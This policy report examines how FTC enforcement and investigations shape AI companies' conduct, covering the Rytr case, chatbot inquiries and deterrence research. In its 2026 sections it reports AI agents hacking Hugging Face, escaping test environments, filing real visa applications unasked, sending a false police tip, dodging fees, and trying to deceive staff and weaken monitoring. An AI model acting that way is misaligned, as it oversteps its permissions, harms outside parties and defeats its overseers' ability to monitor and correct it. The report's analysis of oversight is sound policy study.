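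The commissioners approved the case against Rytr by three votes to two. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, agreed that a supplier can be liable if its product is itself deceptive, like the falsely labeled woolens in a 1922 Supreme Court case. But he argued that an honest customer could use Rytr's draft as a starting point for an honest review, and that the FTC had not identified any posted review that Rytr had drafted. If a product has both lawful and unlawful uses, he argued, the FTC must show that the seller knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer would deceive people. Otherwise the makers of pencils and word processors would be liable too. He conceded that he might have backed the case if the tool had no legitimate use.

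Ferguson also thought it too early for the FTC to regulate AI so aggressively, and warned of "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle". He joined the dissent of his colleague Melissa Holyoak, which addressed the unfairness charge. Holyoak (2024) argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that the FTC could not show a likely injury to consumers from drafts nobody had posted, and that it had ignored the benefits of a tool that saves reviewers time. She also objected to using settlements to advance theories that a court would probably reject. She wrote that other companies read the settlements and may change what they do for fear of being next.

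The product-testing and advocacy group Consumer Reports (2024) replied that Rytr had designed the tool so that fake reviews were by far its most likely use. The FTC had already required companies to guard against misuse by others in nearly a hundred data security cases since 2005. It had also sued Qchex, which let customers print checks on bank accounts without verifying that they controlled the accounts. Consumer Reports argued that this was not strict liability, because the unfairness test weighs costs against benefits and requires only precautions that are worth their cost.

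This argument supports the unfairness charge better than the deception charge, because unfairness does not depend on anything Rytr told anyone. It does not resolve Ferguson's factual objection, though the figures on heavy users come closest to doing so. Someone who generates 39,200 reviews of counterfeit-style goods in a month is not polishing honest drafts, and the evidence was in Rytr's own records. But the FTC did not allege that Rytr had looked at those records or knew what the reviews were for.

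Consumer groups asked the FTC to make Rytr restrict requests that were clearly for reviews in bulk, but the FTC kept the ban instead. *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024), from the software industry association SIIA, warned of a chilling effect on the entire AI industry. In its December 2024 replies to these comments, the FTC (2024) described the case as "narrowly focused" on its facts and denied that merely offering a review generator was illegal. The replies may have reassured some developers, but Rytr's competitors still could not tell how many reviews a tool could generate without breaking the law.

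The FTC's order against Rytr became final on December 16, 2024. The AI Action Plan later directed the FTC to review its past orders for undue burdens on AI, and on December 22, 2025, Ferguson, by then the chairman, and Mark Meador, the only other commissioner, set the Rytr order aside. They reasoned in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the facts in the complaint did not amount to a violation, so the order protected nobody and any burden it placed on AI was undue. Because Rytr consented, the agency did not have to wait 30 days. The FTC cited no figures on the burden, and the ban had applied to one of 43 features.

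Posting fake reviews is still illegal, so Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the FTC's Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025) overstated the effect of the reversal in calling it "a green light for scammers". Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) notes that the FTC also wrote to companies about its 2024 rule against fake reviews, and concludes that the agency's attention had moved from the tool to the people who post fake reviews.

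The FTC did not abandon the doctrine behind its first charge. In the Cox case it used "means and instrumentalities" against the two smaller firms because they had given Cox misleading sales material to pass on to its customers, a use that Ferguson's dissent had accepted. A developer can now expect trouble for its own false statements, including those it gives to resellers, and much less for what strangers do with a general tool. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* (October 2026) that Ferguson has also begun to insist that companies answer for what their AI agents do, arguing that nobody blames a tool for following instructions. That is compatible with his dissent, because in that case the customer, not the company, gave the instructions.

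### Whether other companies changed

Both sides in the Rytr dispute assumed that the FTC's actions would influence other companies. Critics of the order expected it to make developers hold back useful tools, and the Consumer Federation expected its reversal to encourage scammers. Neither prediction is evidence that any company changed its behavior, and the order lasted barely a year, which is a short time for either effect to show.

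The most direct test of general deterrence would count AI claims in advertising before and after September 2024 and check how many were true. Lawyers instead cite the number of cases, which measures what the FTC did. A steady flow of cases can mean that sellers are ignoring the earlier ones, or that the FTC is looking harder. For example, if 1,000 companies make false AI claims in a year and the FTC catches one in 200, it brings five cases. If 400 of those companies then stop and the FTC catches one in 50 of the rest, it brings 12 cases, more than double, even though 40% fewer companies are making false claims. It is equally possible that false claims have grown faster than the FTC's caseload, because AI products have multiplied since 2024.

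Reporters exposed Cox's Active Listening pitch in December 2023, nine months before Operation AI Comply, so the sweep cannot have deterred it. A false claim first made in 2026 would be better evidence that the earlier cases had failed to deter companies.

Some of the companies the FTC pursued had already received a warning. DoNotPay's chief executive promised the State Bar of California in January 2022 to stop calling the service a robot lawyer. In June 2023 the company assured the bar that the phrase was gone from its website and social media, but it was still in the Apple and Google app stores that November. Rite Aid was already under a 2010 FTC order on data security, which the FTC alleged it had also broken. The owner of Passive Scaling faced refund demands and lawsuits from customers, and reopened under the name FBA Machine. Because the FTC chose which companies to pursue, these cases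 are poor evidence of how often warnings work. They do show that some sellers will carry on until disobedience becomes expensive, which is the purpose of the $53,088 penalty. When nothing more is reported after an order, the company may have obeyed, or nobody may have checked.

Consumer Reports supported the Rytr order but doubted that past enforcement had deterred much. It wrote that cases over fake endorsements had been so sporadic and weak that marketers might reasonably find the profits worth the small risk of getting caught. AI claims have received more concentrated attention, and law firms have warned companies about them. Fleischaker advises companies to check website copy and pitch decks for AI claims, separate plans from present capabilities, and keep test results from the time they make a claim. This advice is easier to follow than most of what lawyers drew from the 2023 joint statement,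 since a marketing department can quickly delete a sentence. The advice shows that enforcement has been noticed, but not that companies have changed what they do.

The National Advertising Division (NAD), an industry body whose decisions have no legal force, also reviews AI claims, which gives larger advertisers another reason to be careful. Fleischaker notes that it has objected to companies advertising features they had not yet released. In 2025 it made that objection to Apple's "available now" claim for its AI features, and Apple agreed to follow its recommendation. A study comparing the number of advertisements before and after FTC action would have to separate changes prompted by the NAD from any prompted by the FTC.

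Most of the FTC's targets were small, and almost none built the models that other companies' products depend on. Rytr earned $3.8 million in the year to May 2023. DoNotPay connected its service to OpenAI's model, but the FTC pursued only DoNotPay, over its advertising. Cox was a bigger business, but it was selling email lists. The cases are therefore most likely to have influenced firms that package AI for sale and write the advertisements. So far, the FTC has mainly demanded information from the builders of leading models.

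## FTC investigations of chatbot makers and leading AI developers

Since 2023 the FTC has opened three inquiries into the harm that leading companies' chatbots and models may do to consumers. It investigated OpenAI in 2023, questioned seven makers of companion chatbots in 2025, and began investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others in 2026. None appears to have produced a public complaint or settlement, so any effect on what the companies did would have come from the inquiries themselves.

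### How a demand for documents changes conduct

A company that receives a civil investigative demand from the FTC starts spending money on it in the first week, as lawyers negotiate its scope with agency staff, engineers search for records, and managers put other work aside. This expense is a weak reason to change a product, because the company pays it either way.

The stronger reason is that an investigation is no longer a remote possibility. Suppose a company could fix a risky feature for $4 million. If the company were investigated, the fix would cut the chance of an adverse finding from 30% to 15%, and a finding would cost $40 million. Once an investigation is under way, the fix saves an expected $6 million, so it is worth making. If the company thinks there is only a 5% chance of an investigation, the fix saves an expected $300,000, which is less than it costs.

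An FTC demand for information also changes what employees write and read. The company must stop deleting records that may be relevant, and in January 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department rewrote their standard preservation instructions to name workplace chat tools and disappearing messages. A manager who gets a written warning about a model now knows that FTC staff may read it. The company must also answer written questions about how it tests for a particular harm, and an official must swear that the response is complete. If the company runs no such test, starting one is the easiest way to avoid an embarrassing answer next time.

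Executives who expect to testify under oath have a personal reason to find out what their staff knew, and the records can be alarming. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI disregarded employees' security concerns months before its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source models. The FTC keeps such records confidential, but private plaintiffs can ask the company for the same ones.

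Some companies respond by creating fewer records. Lawyers may tell staff to phone instead of writing, or run safety tests under attorney-client privilege, as Workday did with its bias tests. A company may also avoid research that could turn up harm. In September 2025, current and former Meta employees told Congress that after a leak of internal studies, company lawyers had restricted research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied this.

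A 6(b) order puts less pressure on a company than a case would, because it only opens a study. But the FTC usually announces which companies received the orders, and it can use the answers to decide whom to investigate. Each company also knows that FTC staff will compare its answers with its competitors'.

### The OpenAI investigation of 2023

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed payment details of about 1.2% of paying subscribers. Ten days later the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and halt new releases of its models. Italy's data protection authority ordered a temporary block on ChatGPT the same week. In late April OpenAI gave users a setting to keep their conversations out of its training data, and Italy lifted the block.

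The Washington Post published a copy of the FTC's demand on July 13. In about 20 pages, FTC staff asked whether OpenAI had broken consumer protection law through its privacy and security practices, or by harming people, including by damaging their reputations. They wanted details of the March bug and of complaints that ChatGPT had made false or disparaging statements about real people. They also asked how OpenAI trained, tested and advertised its models, and for any research on how well users understood that the answers could be wrong. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it was "very disappointing to see the FTC's request start with a leak", but that the company would cooperate.

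OpenAI's clearest privacy change, the training setting, followed the Italian order and came before the FTC's demand became public. Later changes that OpenAI attributed to the FTC are hard to find. On July 21, eight days after the leak, OpenAI and six other companies promised the White House that they would test models for safety before release, so any change in testing that summer could plausibly have come from that promise instead.

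Private litigation also gave OpenAI a reason to warn users about errors. In June 2023 the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation because ChatGPT had falsely said he was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong.

The FTC does not appear to have announced how its investigation of OpenAI ended. In July 2025 the AI Action Plan directed the agency to review past orders, like Rytr's, and investigations begun under the previous administration, and the OpenAI investigation was an obvious candidate. The best-supported effect of the investigation is therefore that OpenAI had to assemble answers for the agency. No outsider knows whether anything in those answers led its engineers to change the product.

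### Companion chatbots and minors

On September 11, 2025, the FTC sent 6(b) orders about companion chatbots to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. These chatbots imitate a friend, a confidant or a romantic partner. The FTC asked how the companies made money from users' attention, how they approved characters, and how they tested for harm before and after release. It also asked how they enforced age limits, what they told parents, and what they did with personal information from conversations. The commissioners approved the orders unanimously. One of them, Mark Meador, wrote that the FTC should not hesitate to act if later inquiries showed violations.

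Three of the companies made well-documented changes for minors on both sides of that date.

| Company | Before the orders | After the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | October 2024: pop-ups pointing users to a suicide hotline, and a notice after an hour of use. December 2024: a separate, more cautious model for teenagers. March 2025: weekly activity reports for parents. | October 29, 2025: announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25, with a shrinking daily time limit until then. |
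| OpenAI | August 26 and September 2, 2025: promised parental controls, and promised to route conversations with distressed users to models that reason for longer. | September 16, 2025: announced a system to estimate users' ages. September 29: released the parental controls. January 2026: began using age estimates in ChatGPT. |
| Meta | August 2025: deleted internal guidelines that had allowed romantic conversations with children, and began training its chatbots to avoid romance, self-harm and eating disorders with teenagers. | October 2025: announced that parents would be able to switch off chats with AI characters. January 2026: announced a pause in teenagers' access to the characters. |

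The FTC's orders cannot have prompted the earlier changes, which have other clear causes. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and the company announced the hotline pop-ups the same day. OpenAI first promised parental controls on August 26, 2025, the day Matthew and Maria Raine sued it over the suicide of their 16-year-old son. Meta deleted its guidelines after Reuters asked about them. On August 25, 44 attorneys general warned the industry that they would hold companies accountable for harming children.

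The causes of the later changes are harder to identify. OpenAI released its parental controls 18 days after the orders, but on a schedule it had already set. It had set its deadline two days before The Wall Street Journal reported, on September 4, that the FTC was preparing to question chatbot companies. At most, the FTC gave OpenAI a reason to meet that deadline.

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors is the change most likely to have resulted from the FTC's orders. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators in explaining the decision, but it did not name the FTC. It was also under pressure from others. Texas's attorney general had been investigating it since December 2024, and more families had sued it in September 2025. On October 13, California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, and on October 28, the day before Character.AI announced the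 ban, two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

SB 243 cannot fully explain the ban, because a company could have complied with the law and kept its teenage customers. The law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

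The FTC's orders alone cannot explain Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors. All seven companies received similar questions, but only Character.AI announced such a change within two months. It faced lawsuits from several families and sold little besides companions, so a court defeat threatened it more than it threatened Alphabet or Snap. It also had less to lose from the change, since its chief executive said that minors made up under 10% of its users. The FTC may well have added to the pressure, but lawsuits better explain why the companies responded differently. Litigation could also explain Meta's pause in January 2026, because a New Mexico trial over child safety on its platforms was about to begin.

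These are changes to the products themselves, which makes them stronger evidence than anything from the 2023 investigation. It is unknown whether fewer teenagers came to harm. OpenAI's and Character.AI's changes depend on correctly identifying minors, so a teenager who is taken for an adult gets the adult product.

The FTC does not appear to have published results from the companion chatbot study. Its studies can take years. Orders sent in January 2024 about AI partnerships led to a staff report a year later, and orders sent to social media companies in December 2020 led to one in September 2024. Meanwhile, Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August 2026. Ambrose's employer, the think tank ITIF, opposes many of them, but the count shows how much pressure companies also faced from state legislatures.

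### AI agents outside their test environments

The 2026 investigation concerns AI agents, models that carry out tasks by operating software themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that more than 1,000 of its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic also reported agents that had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. On September 30 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating both companies and others, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

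Officials have given different accounts of when the FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic began. Constantin (2026), in *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*, reports that an FTC spokesperson said it began in the summer, while a senior official told the New York Post that it had started "a few weeks ago". The senior official also said it began before the Hugging Face hack, which is hard to reconcile with "a few weeks" at the end of September. If the investigation did come first, it was not a response to the hack, though the hack has since given the FTC much more to ask about.

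The investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, according to Capelouto and Gold's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026). Outside testers often know things about a model that its developer has not published. If the FTC can obtain their notes, developers may share less with them. Developers may also conclude that hiding a problem is pointless when the FTC can ask the tester.

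#### Ferguson's case for using existing law

On September 15, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of AI companies that asked for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Ten days later, at a Reuters event, he argued that Congress should consider new powers only if consumer protection and product liability law proved insufficient. He objected to describing agents as if they were people, because such language helps companies avoid blame. Zweifel-Keegan, who directs the Washington office of the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes him as saying that "audit trails tell the real story" and infers that companies will need detailed logs of who authorized each task, what permissions the agent had and which limits applied.

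Ferguson's comparison of agents to tools is strongest when a person orders an agent to do something harmful. In some of the recent incidents, nobody gave such an order. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic had assigned to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model, without being told to, found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over two separate months.

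Intent matters less under the FTC Act than under hacking law. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that hacking statutes fit AI agents badly, and the main federal one applies only when a person intentionally accesses a computer. The FTC can find a practice unfair without proving intent. It can ask whether the company took reasonable precautions, as it did when it accused Rite Aid of using face recognition without testing it.

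But the FTC must also show substantial injury to consumers, and the State Department processed none of the 20 applications. An agent's attack on a company's servers injures the company but may not injure ordinary customers. Deception looks easier to prove if a developer told customers its safeguards were better than its records showed. That may be why the FTC asked for marketing materials and privacy policies along with records of the incidents.

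#### The demands and the companies' responses

The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Curi's source said the FTC planned to question top executives and later send demands to other AI organizations.

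OpenAI replied that safety remained a top priority and that it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Early news reports carried no statement from Anthropic. On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The same day, Anthropic officially filed to sell shares to the public, and it warned investors in the filing that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. A company about to sell shares has an unusually strong reason to settle an investigation quickly, because investors will pay less for the shares while the investigation is open.

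#### What changed, and why

Both companies have disclosed more since the FTC confirmed its investigation. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, list the main disclosures:

- On October 2 OpenAI reported another hack of an Australian government website.
- On October 9 Anthropic reported the visa applications, a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police, and an agent that had avoided a fee for public data on a state website.
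- On October 20 OpenAI reported that agents doing internal coding work had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring.

The first two came after the FTC's confirmation but before its demands. The companies had been disclosing incidents since at least July, before the public knew of any investigation. They may have decided to publish embarrassing facts before the FTC or a reporter found them. They may also have disclosed more because their agents caused more incidents or they searched old records more thoroughly.

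The White House was also pushing for disclosure. On October 4, President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, with Ferguson as one of its vice chairs. After Anthropic's October 9 disclosure, the task force told AI developers to report incidents immediately and repair any harm, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). California already required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state under SB 53, its 2025 law on advanced models.

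Ferguson's two jobs may conflict. As a vice chair of the task force, he wants developers to report incidents, but as head of the FTC, he can use what they report to build a case. In November the task force recommended at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that report cybersecurity incidents in good faith. But Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) describes this flexibility as relief for companies affected by AI-driven attacks, so developers whose agents carried out the attacks may not qualify. A developer could reasonably respond by defining "incident" narrowly. The document demands discourage this, because a developer that hides an incident now risks having to explain the omission under oath.

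Changes in testing are even harder to trace to the FTC. Lau, Frame and colleagues note in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month. OpenAI also joined Anthropic in pledging to slow development. By then an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning, Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slowdown, and Florida was asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. OpenAI may have known privately that the FTC was investigating, but it had at least as much reason to fear a court order, a new law or another hack.

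On October 16 three federal agencies, not including the FTC, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in the training and testing of agents. The agencies advised developers to limit agents' access to tools and networks and to prevent agents from reaching monitoring systems. Engineers can act on this advice the same day, which they can't do with a subpoena. If developers adopt these practices, the FTC's investigation may have made them more willing to do so, but the advice will have come from other agencies.

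By early December 2026, the FTC had announced no findings. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. Subpoenas from Congress will make it even harder to isolate the effect of those from the FTC.

### When a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

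On September 29, the day before the FTC confirmed its investigation, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and to stop them from hacking other systems. They also promised an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. The text left open whether lawmakers should later make these steps law, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

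Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it. Duball notes that Trump left out the FTC when he listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor as chair, dismissed the agreement in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure".

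Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can nevertheless enforce the promises. The agreement itself doesn't have to be binding, because the FTC needs only a deceptive claim about a company's safeguards. Suppose a developer tells business customers on its website that an independent auditor has confirmed that its AI agents cannot reach outside systems, when the auditor found three ways they could. The FTC could treat this false statement about a present fact like DoNotPay's claims about its robot lawyer.

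The FTC has enforced voluntary codes before. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. One charge was that Google had falsely claimed to follow an advertising industry group's code of conduct, which no law required it to adopt. Google paid a penalty because it was already under a 2011 FTC order. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be under no such order, so a first false claim would probably lead to a settlement without a penalty. That settlement could legally require the company to keep its promises of an auditor and a board committee, but it would not bind the others that signed the accord.

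The FTC has a harder time acting against a company that simply fails to keep a promise. It would have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, that it later claimed to have kept it, or that breaking it was unfair. In 1988 an appeals court upheld an FTC finding against Orkin, a pest control company that had promised more than 200,000 customers a fixed annual fee and then raised it. The FTC had charged Orkin only with unfairness, not deception. But Orkin's customers had contracts and could show exactly how much extra they had paid, whereas a ChatGPT subscriber has no contract with OpenAI about its board committees and would struggle to identify a loss.

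The wording of the accord matters for the same reason. Nobody has defined "robust internal controls", so it is nearly impossible to prove that a company lacked them. It is easy to check whether the company hired an outside auditor or set up a board committee. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to do both and to say as little as possible about the results. That would protect the company from a deception charge but leave customers with less information.

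State attorneys general can use the same approach under their own consumer protection laws, whatever the FTC decides. On October 14, the day the FTC sent its demands, eight states sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

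## Experiments, surveys and studies of earlier enforcement

The FTC's demand to OpenAI and the eight states' lawsuit came on the same day, so if the company changes ChatGPT next year, outsiders will struggle to tell which one caused the change. Researchers can get around this problem by choosing at random who hears about a regulation, or by comparing companies that an agency's action reached with similar companies that it missed. They have used random assignment to study what managers intend to do about AI, and comparison groups to study how earlier enforcement affected online video and workplaces.

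### What managers said they would do

The randomized evidence comes from *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024). The same four researchers gave fuller figures in an earlier working paper, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019). In August 2019 they surveyed US managers online and kept 1,245 of the 2,610 responses. The managers they kept all worked in health care, transportation or retail, at businesses with at least 50 employees.

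Everyone first read that early adopters of AI were beginning to profit from it. A control group then read a general paragraph about the challenges of using AI, including bias, privacy and safety. The other managers read one of four paragraphs about regulation instead:

- **A general AI statute.** The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in Congress, would make companies disclose how their AI systems worked and whom they affected. Managers read that it should take effect in 2020, though Congress never passed it.
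- **An agency's approach.** Each manager read about the agency for their own industry. In health care, the Food and Drug Administration planned to approve AI products before sale. In transportation, the highway safety agency wanted to remove barriers to self-driving cars. In retail, the FTC had held hearings and would probably make companies assess and disclose the effects of their AI.
- **Existing law.** Companies that used AI were already subject to negligence, employment and civil rights law.
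- **Data privacy law.** California's new privacy act would require companies to disclose how they used personal data.

The researchers then asked each manager in how many business processes, from zero to ten, they would use AI the following year. The average answer was 3.4.

| Managers read about | Change in planned AI uses, compared with the control group | As a share of the average | Statistically significant |
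|---|---|---|---|
| A general AI statute | −0.55 | −16% | Yes |
| An agency's approach | −0.39 | −11% | No |
| Existing law | −0.62 | −18% | Yes |
| Data privacy law | −0.44 | −13% | Yes |

All four groups also rated AI safety as more important than the control group did, by about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. None of the four paragraphs clearly changed how much managers worried about layoffs.

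Lee and colleagues concluded that an agency's approach discourages AI adoption less than a general statute does. The figures support this only weakly, because the two estimates differ by 0.17 of a business process and each has a margin of error of about 0.5. The agency estimate also averages three quite different messages, one of which promised managers less regulation. In retail, the agency message was about the FTC. Managers who read it planned between a fifth and a quarter fewer AI uses, about the same reduction as among retail managers who read about the statute. This figure is also imprecise, because only about 100 managers were in the FTC group. Those managers gave more weight to transparency but not to bias, although the paragraph they read listed discrimination among the FTC's concerns.

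The paragraph on existing law is the closest to an enforcement signal, because the 2023 joint statement was also mainly a reminder that existing laws cover AI. This paragraph produced the largest cut in planned adoption, although its effect was not statistically distinguishable from the bill's. Managers evidently had not been thinking about negligence or civil rights law before they read the paragraph. An agency may therefore be able to change adoption plans by repeating what the law already requires, at least among managers who had not heard it before.

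Managers who read about the statute also planned to put 3 percentage points more of their AI budget into developing a strategy, which averaged 15% of the total, and to cut employee training by a similar amount. Managers in the agency group planned to spend about 2 points more on strategy and about 2 points less on buying AI from vendors, though both results were only borderline significant. Extra strategy work is closer to paperwork than to a better product, but lower spending on vendors would reduce sales for the companies that build the software.

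Small firms accounted for most of the fall in planned adoption. At firms with less than $10 million in revenue, managers who read about an agency planned roughly 16% fewer AI uses, compared with 3% fewer at larger firms. This may not happen outside an experiment. The researchers showed the paragraph to every manager, but an agency can't reach them all, and small companies in Parrillo's interviews rarely heard about guidance.

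The experiment's main limitation is that it measured intent. Managers answered within minutes of reading a paragraph, and the survey took about seven minutes in all. In *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, a summary for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, the researchers note that their findings concern managers' choices and not what companies did. The sample was also unusual, because about three quarters of the managers reported that their firms already used machine learning, whereas the survey's introduction put the share of companies with any AI capability at 47%. The researchers tested more than 20 outcomes for each paragraph, so a few of the smaller effects are probably due to chance. Also, a company that uses AI in fewer processes has not necessarily made any of its AI systems safer.

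*The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (2020) reports experiments in which people acted as managers deciding whether to use AI for hiring and lending. Those who read that bias in algorithms was inescapable became more likely to keep human reviewers and to expect lawsuits. This happened without any agency action, so a rise in fear of litigation after an agency's statement could also come from journalists or campaigners.

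Linking survey answers to records of what companies do can show whether stated plans lead to action. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) reports an experiment in which German tax advisers received information about how much of their work AI could automate. The share planning to adopt AI rose by 9.4 percentage points. Nearly all the advisers agreed to have their answers linked to outside data, which showed no change in job advertisements over the following months. This matched their survey answers, which had shown no change in hiring plans. The researchers did not check AI adoption against outside data. A similar experiment could use a regulatory message and then track which software the companies bought.

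### Regulation as an argument inside companies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies, published by August 2025, of people who work on AI products. It found that employees who want more testing for bias or safety often cite regulation to persuade their managers to pay for it. This argument works best in companies that already have legal and compliance departments. They also point to lower long-term costs, customer demand and tools that make the work easier.

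According to Deng and colleagues, many of the studies indicate that companies wrote internal policies and created specialist jobs because they expected regulation, before anyone could enforce it. Practitioners cited rules in force, such as Europe's privacy law and financial regulation, and rules still to come, such as the EU's AI Act. Australian practitioners traced their awareness of the subject to their government's voluntary AI ethics principles. This is some evidence that a nonbinding document can get attention, but practitioners in the United States and Britain more often first learned about the subject from company policies and public debate.

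Regulators also appear to influence which problems companies take seriously. Four of the reviewed studies asked practitioners to rank values such as privacy, fairness and safety, and practitioners put privacy first in all four. Deng and colleagues connect this to privacy law, which has had the longest time to shape companies' habits. Fairness ranked near the top in two of the studies and lower in the others. Because the studies asked about values rather than laws or agencies, they cannot show whether the FTC matters more to a company than California or Brussels does. The manager experiment also asked who was primarily responsible for ethical problems with AI. About 39% of managers named managers themselves, 21% vendors, 17% government agencies and 4% the courts.

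The studies in the review from before 2022 mostly describe bias testing as improvised by individual employees, while many since 2023 describe established procedures and specialist staff. The EEOC, the CFPB and the FTC published much of their advice on AI during the same years, but software companies also released free testing tools, the EU negotiated the AI Act, and ChatGPT brought AI to public attention, all of which may have contributed to the change. Researchers may also have interviewed different kinds of companies in the later studies.

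Deng and colleagues also warn of "symbolic compliance", meaning paperwork that leaves the product unchanged. Some studies of finance, hiring and health care found companies that listed fairness testing as a requirement but didn't assign anyone with the skills to do it. Black and colleagues, by contrast, heard about dedicated fair lending units, and the difference may be that those lenders faced examiners. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies gave this work lower priority than building and releasing products.

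The review has two weaknesses as evidence about enforcement. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft, which has an interest in how regulators view the industry. More importantly, 106 of the studies relied on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. An employee who reports winning a budget argument by citing the threat of regulation usually cannot know what the company would have done without that threat.

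### YouTube after its settlement with the FTC

The FTC's settlement with YouTube allows a much cleaner comparison. The FTC accused YouTube of breaking the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, the law behind the Kurbo case, by collecting children's data for personalized advertisements without their parents' consent. On September 4, 2019, YouTube's owner agreed to pay $170 million. YouTube also promised to identify videos made for children and stop collecting data from their viewers. On January 1, 2020, it switched off personalized advertising on those videos worldwide, along with comments, notifications and most personalized recommendations.

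In *COPPAcalypse?*, Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured how the settlement affected video creators. They followed 5,066 popular American channels from July 2018 to December 2020. Before the settlement, 697 channels had made only children's videos, 597 had made some, and 3,772 had made none. The last group served as the comparison because the new restrictions did not apply to its videos.

The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts changes common to all channels. Suppose that children's channels cut their output from 100 videos to 90 while other channels raised theirs from 100 to 110. A before-and-after comparison would show a 10% fall. But if children's channels would have grown like the rest without the settlement, they would have made 110 videos, so the settlement reduced their output by about 18%, from 110 to 90.

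The published version of *COPPAcalypse?* reports that children's channels produced 18% fewer videos and received 20% fewer views than they would have without the settlement. Quality also fell. The share of original material, as opposed to clips a channel had used before, dropped by 9%, and the share of videos with captions written by a person, which are more accurate than automatic ones, dropped by 28%.

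Johnson and colleagues found that 17.5% of children's channels released nothing in 2020, compared with about 5% of other channels. Channels that made both kinds of video moved toward content for older viewers. Smaller channels lost more of their audience than large ones, probably because personalized recommendations had helped viewers find them. The output of children's videos stayed below its earlier level until the data ended in December 2020, a year after the change.

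The comparison would exaggerate the gap if advertisers moved money from children's channels to the others. The researchers checked for this by comparing children's channels with their own output a year earlier. Their data on views begin only in October 2019, after the announcement, so the baseline for the 20% figure is three months long. The sample includes only channels that were still popular in June 2021, which probably makes the estimates too small because it leaves out the worst-hit channels.

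It is less clear how much of the damage the FTC caused. Collins notes in *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids' Privacy* that some of the settlement's terms went further than the statute. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, YouTube then went further than the settlement by building software to find mislabeled children's videos and removing features such as comments. Johnson and colleagues add that the law allows some personalization that doesn't involve building a profile of the viewer. A large company that has just paid $170 million may prefer to switch off a whole category of features rather than argue about which ones are legal.

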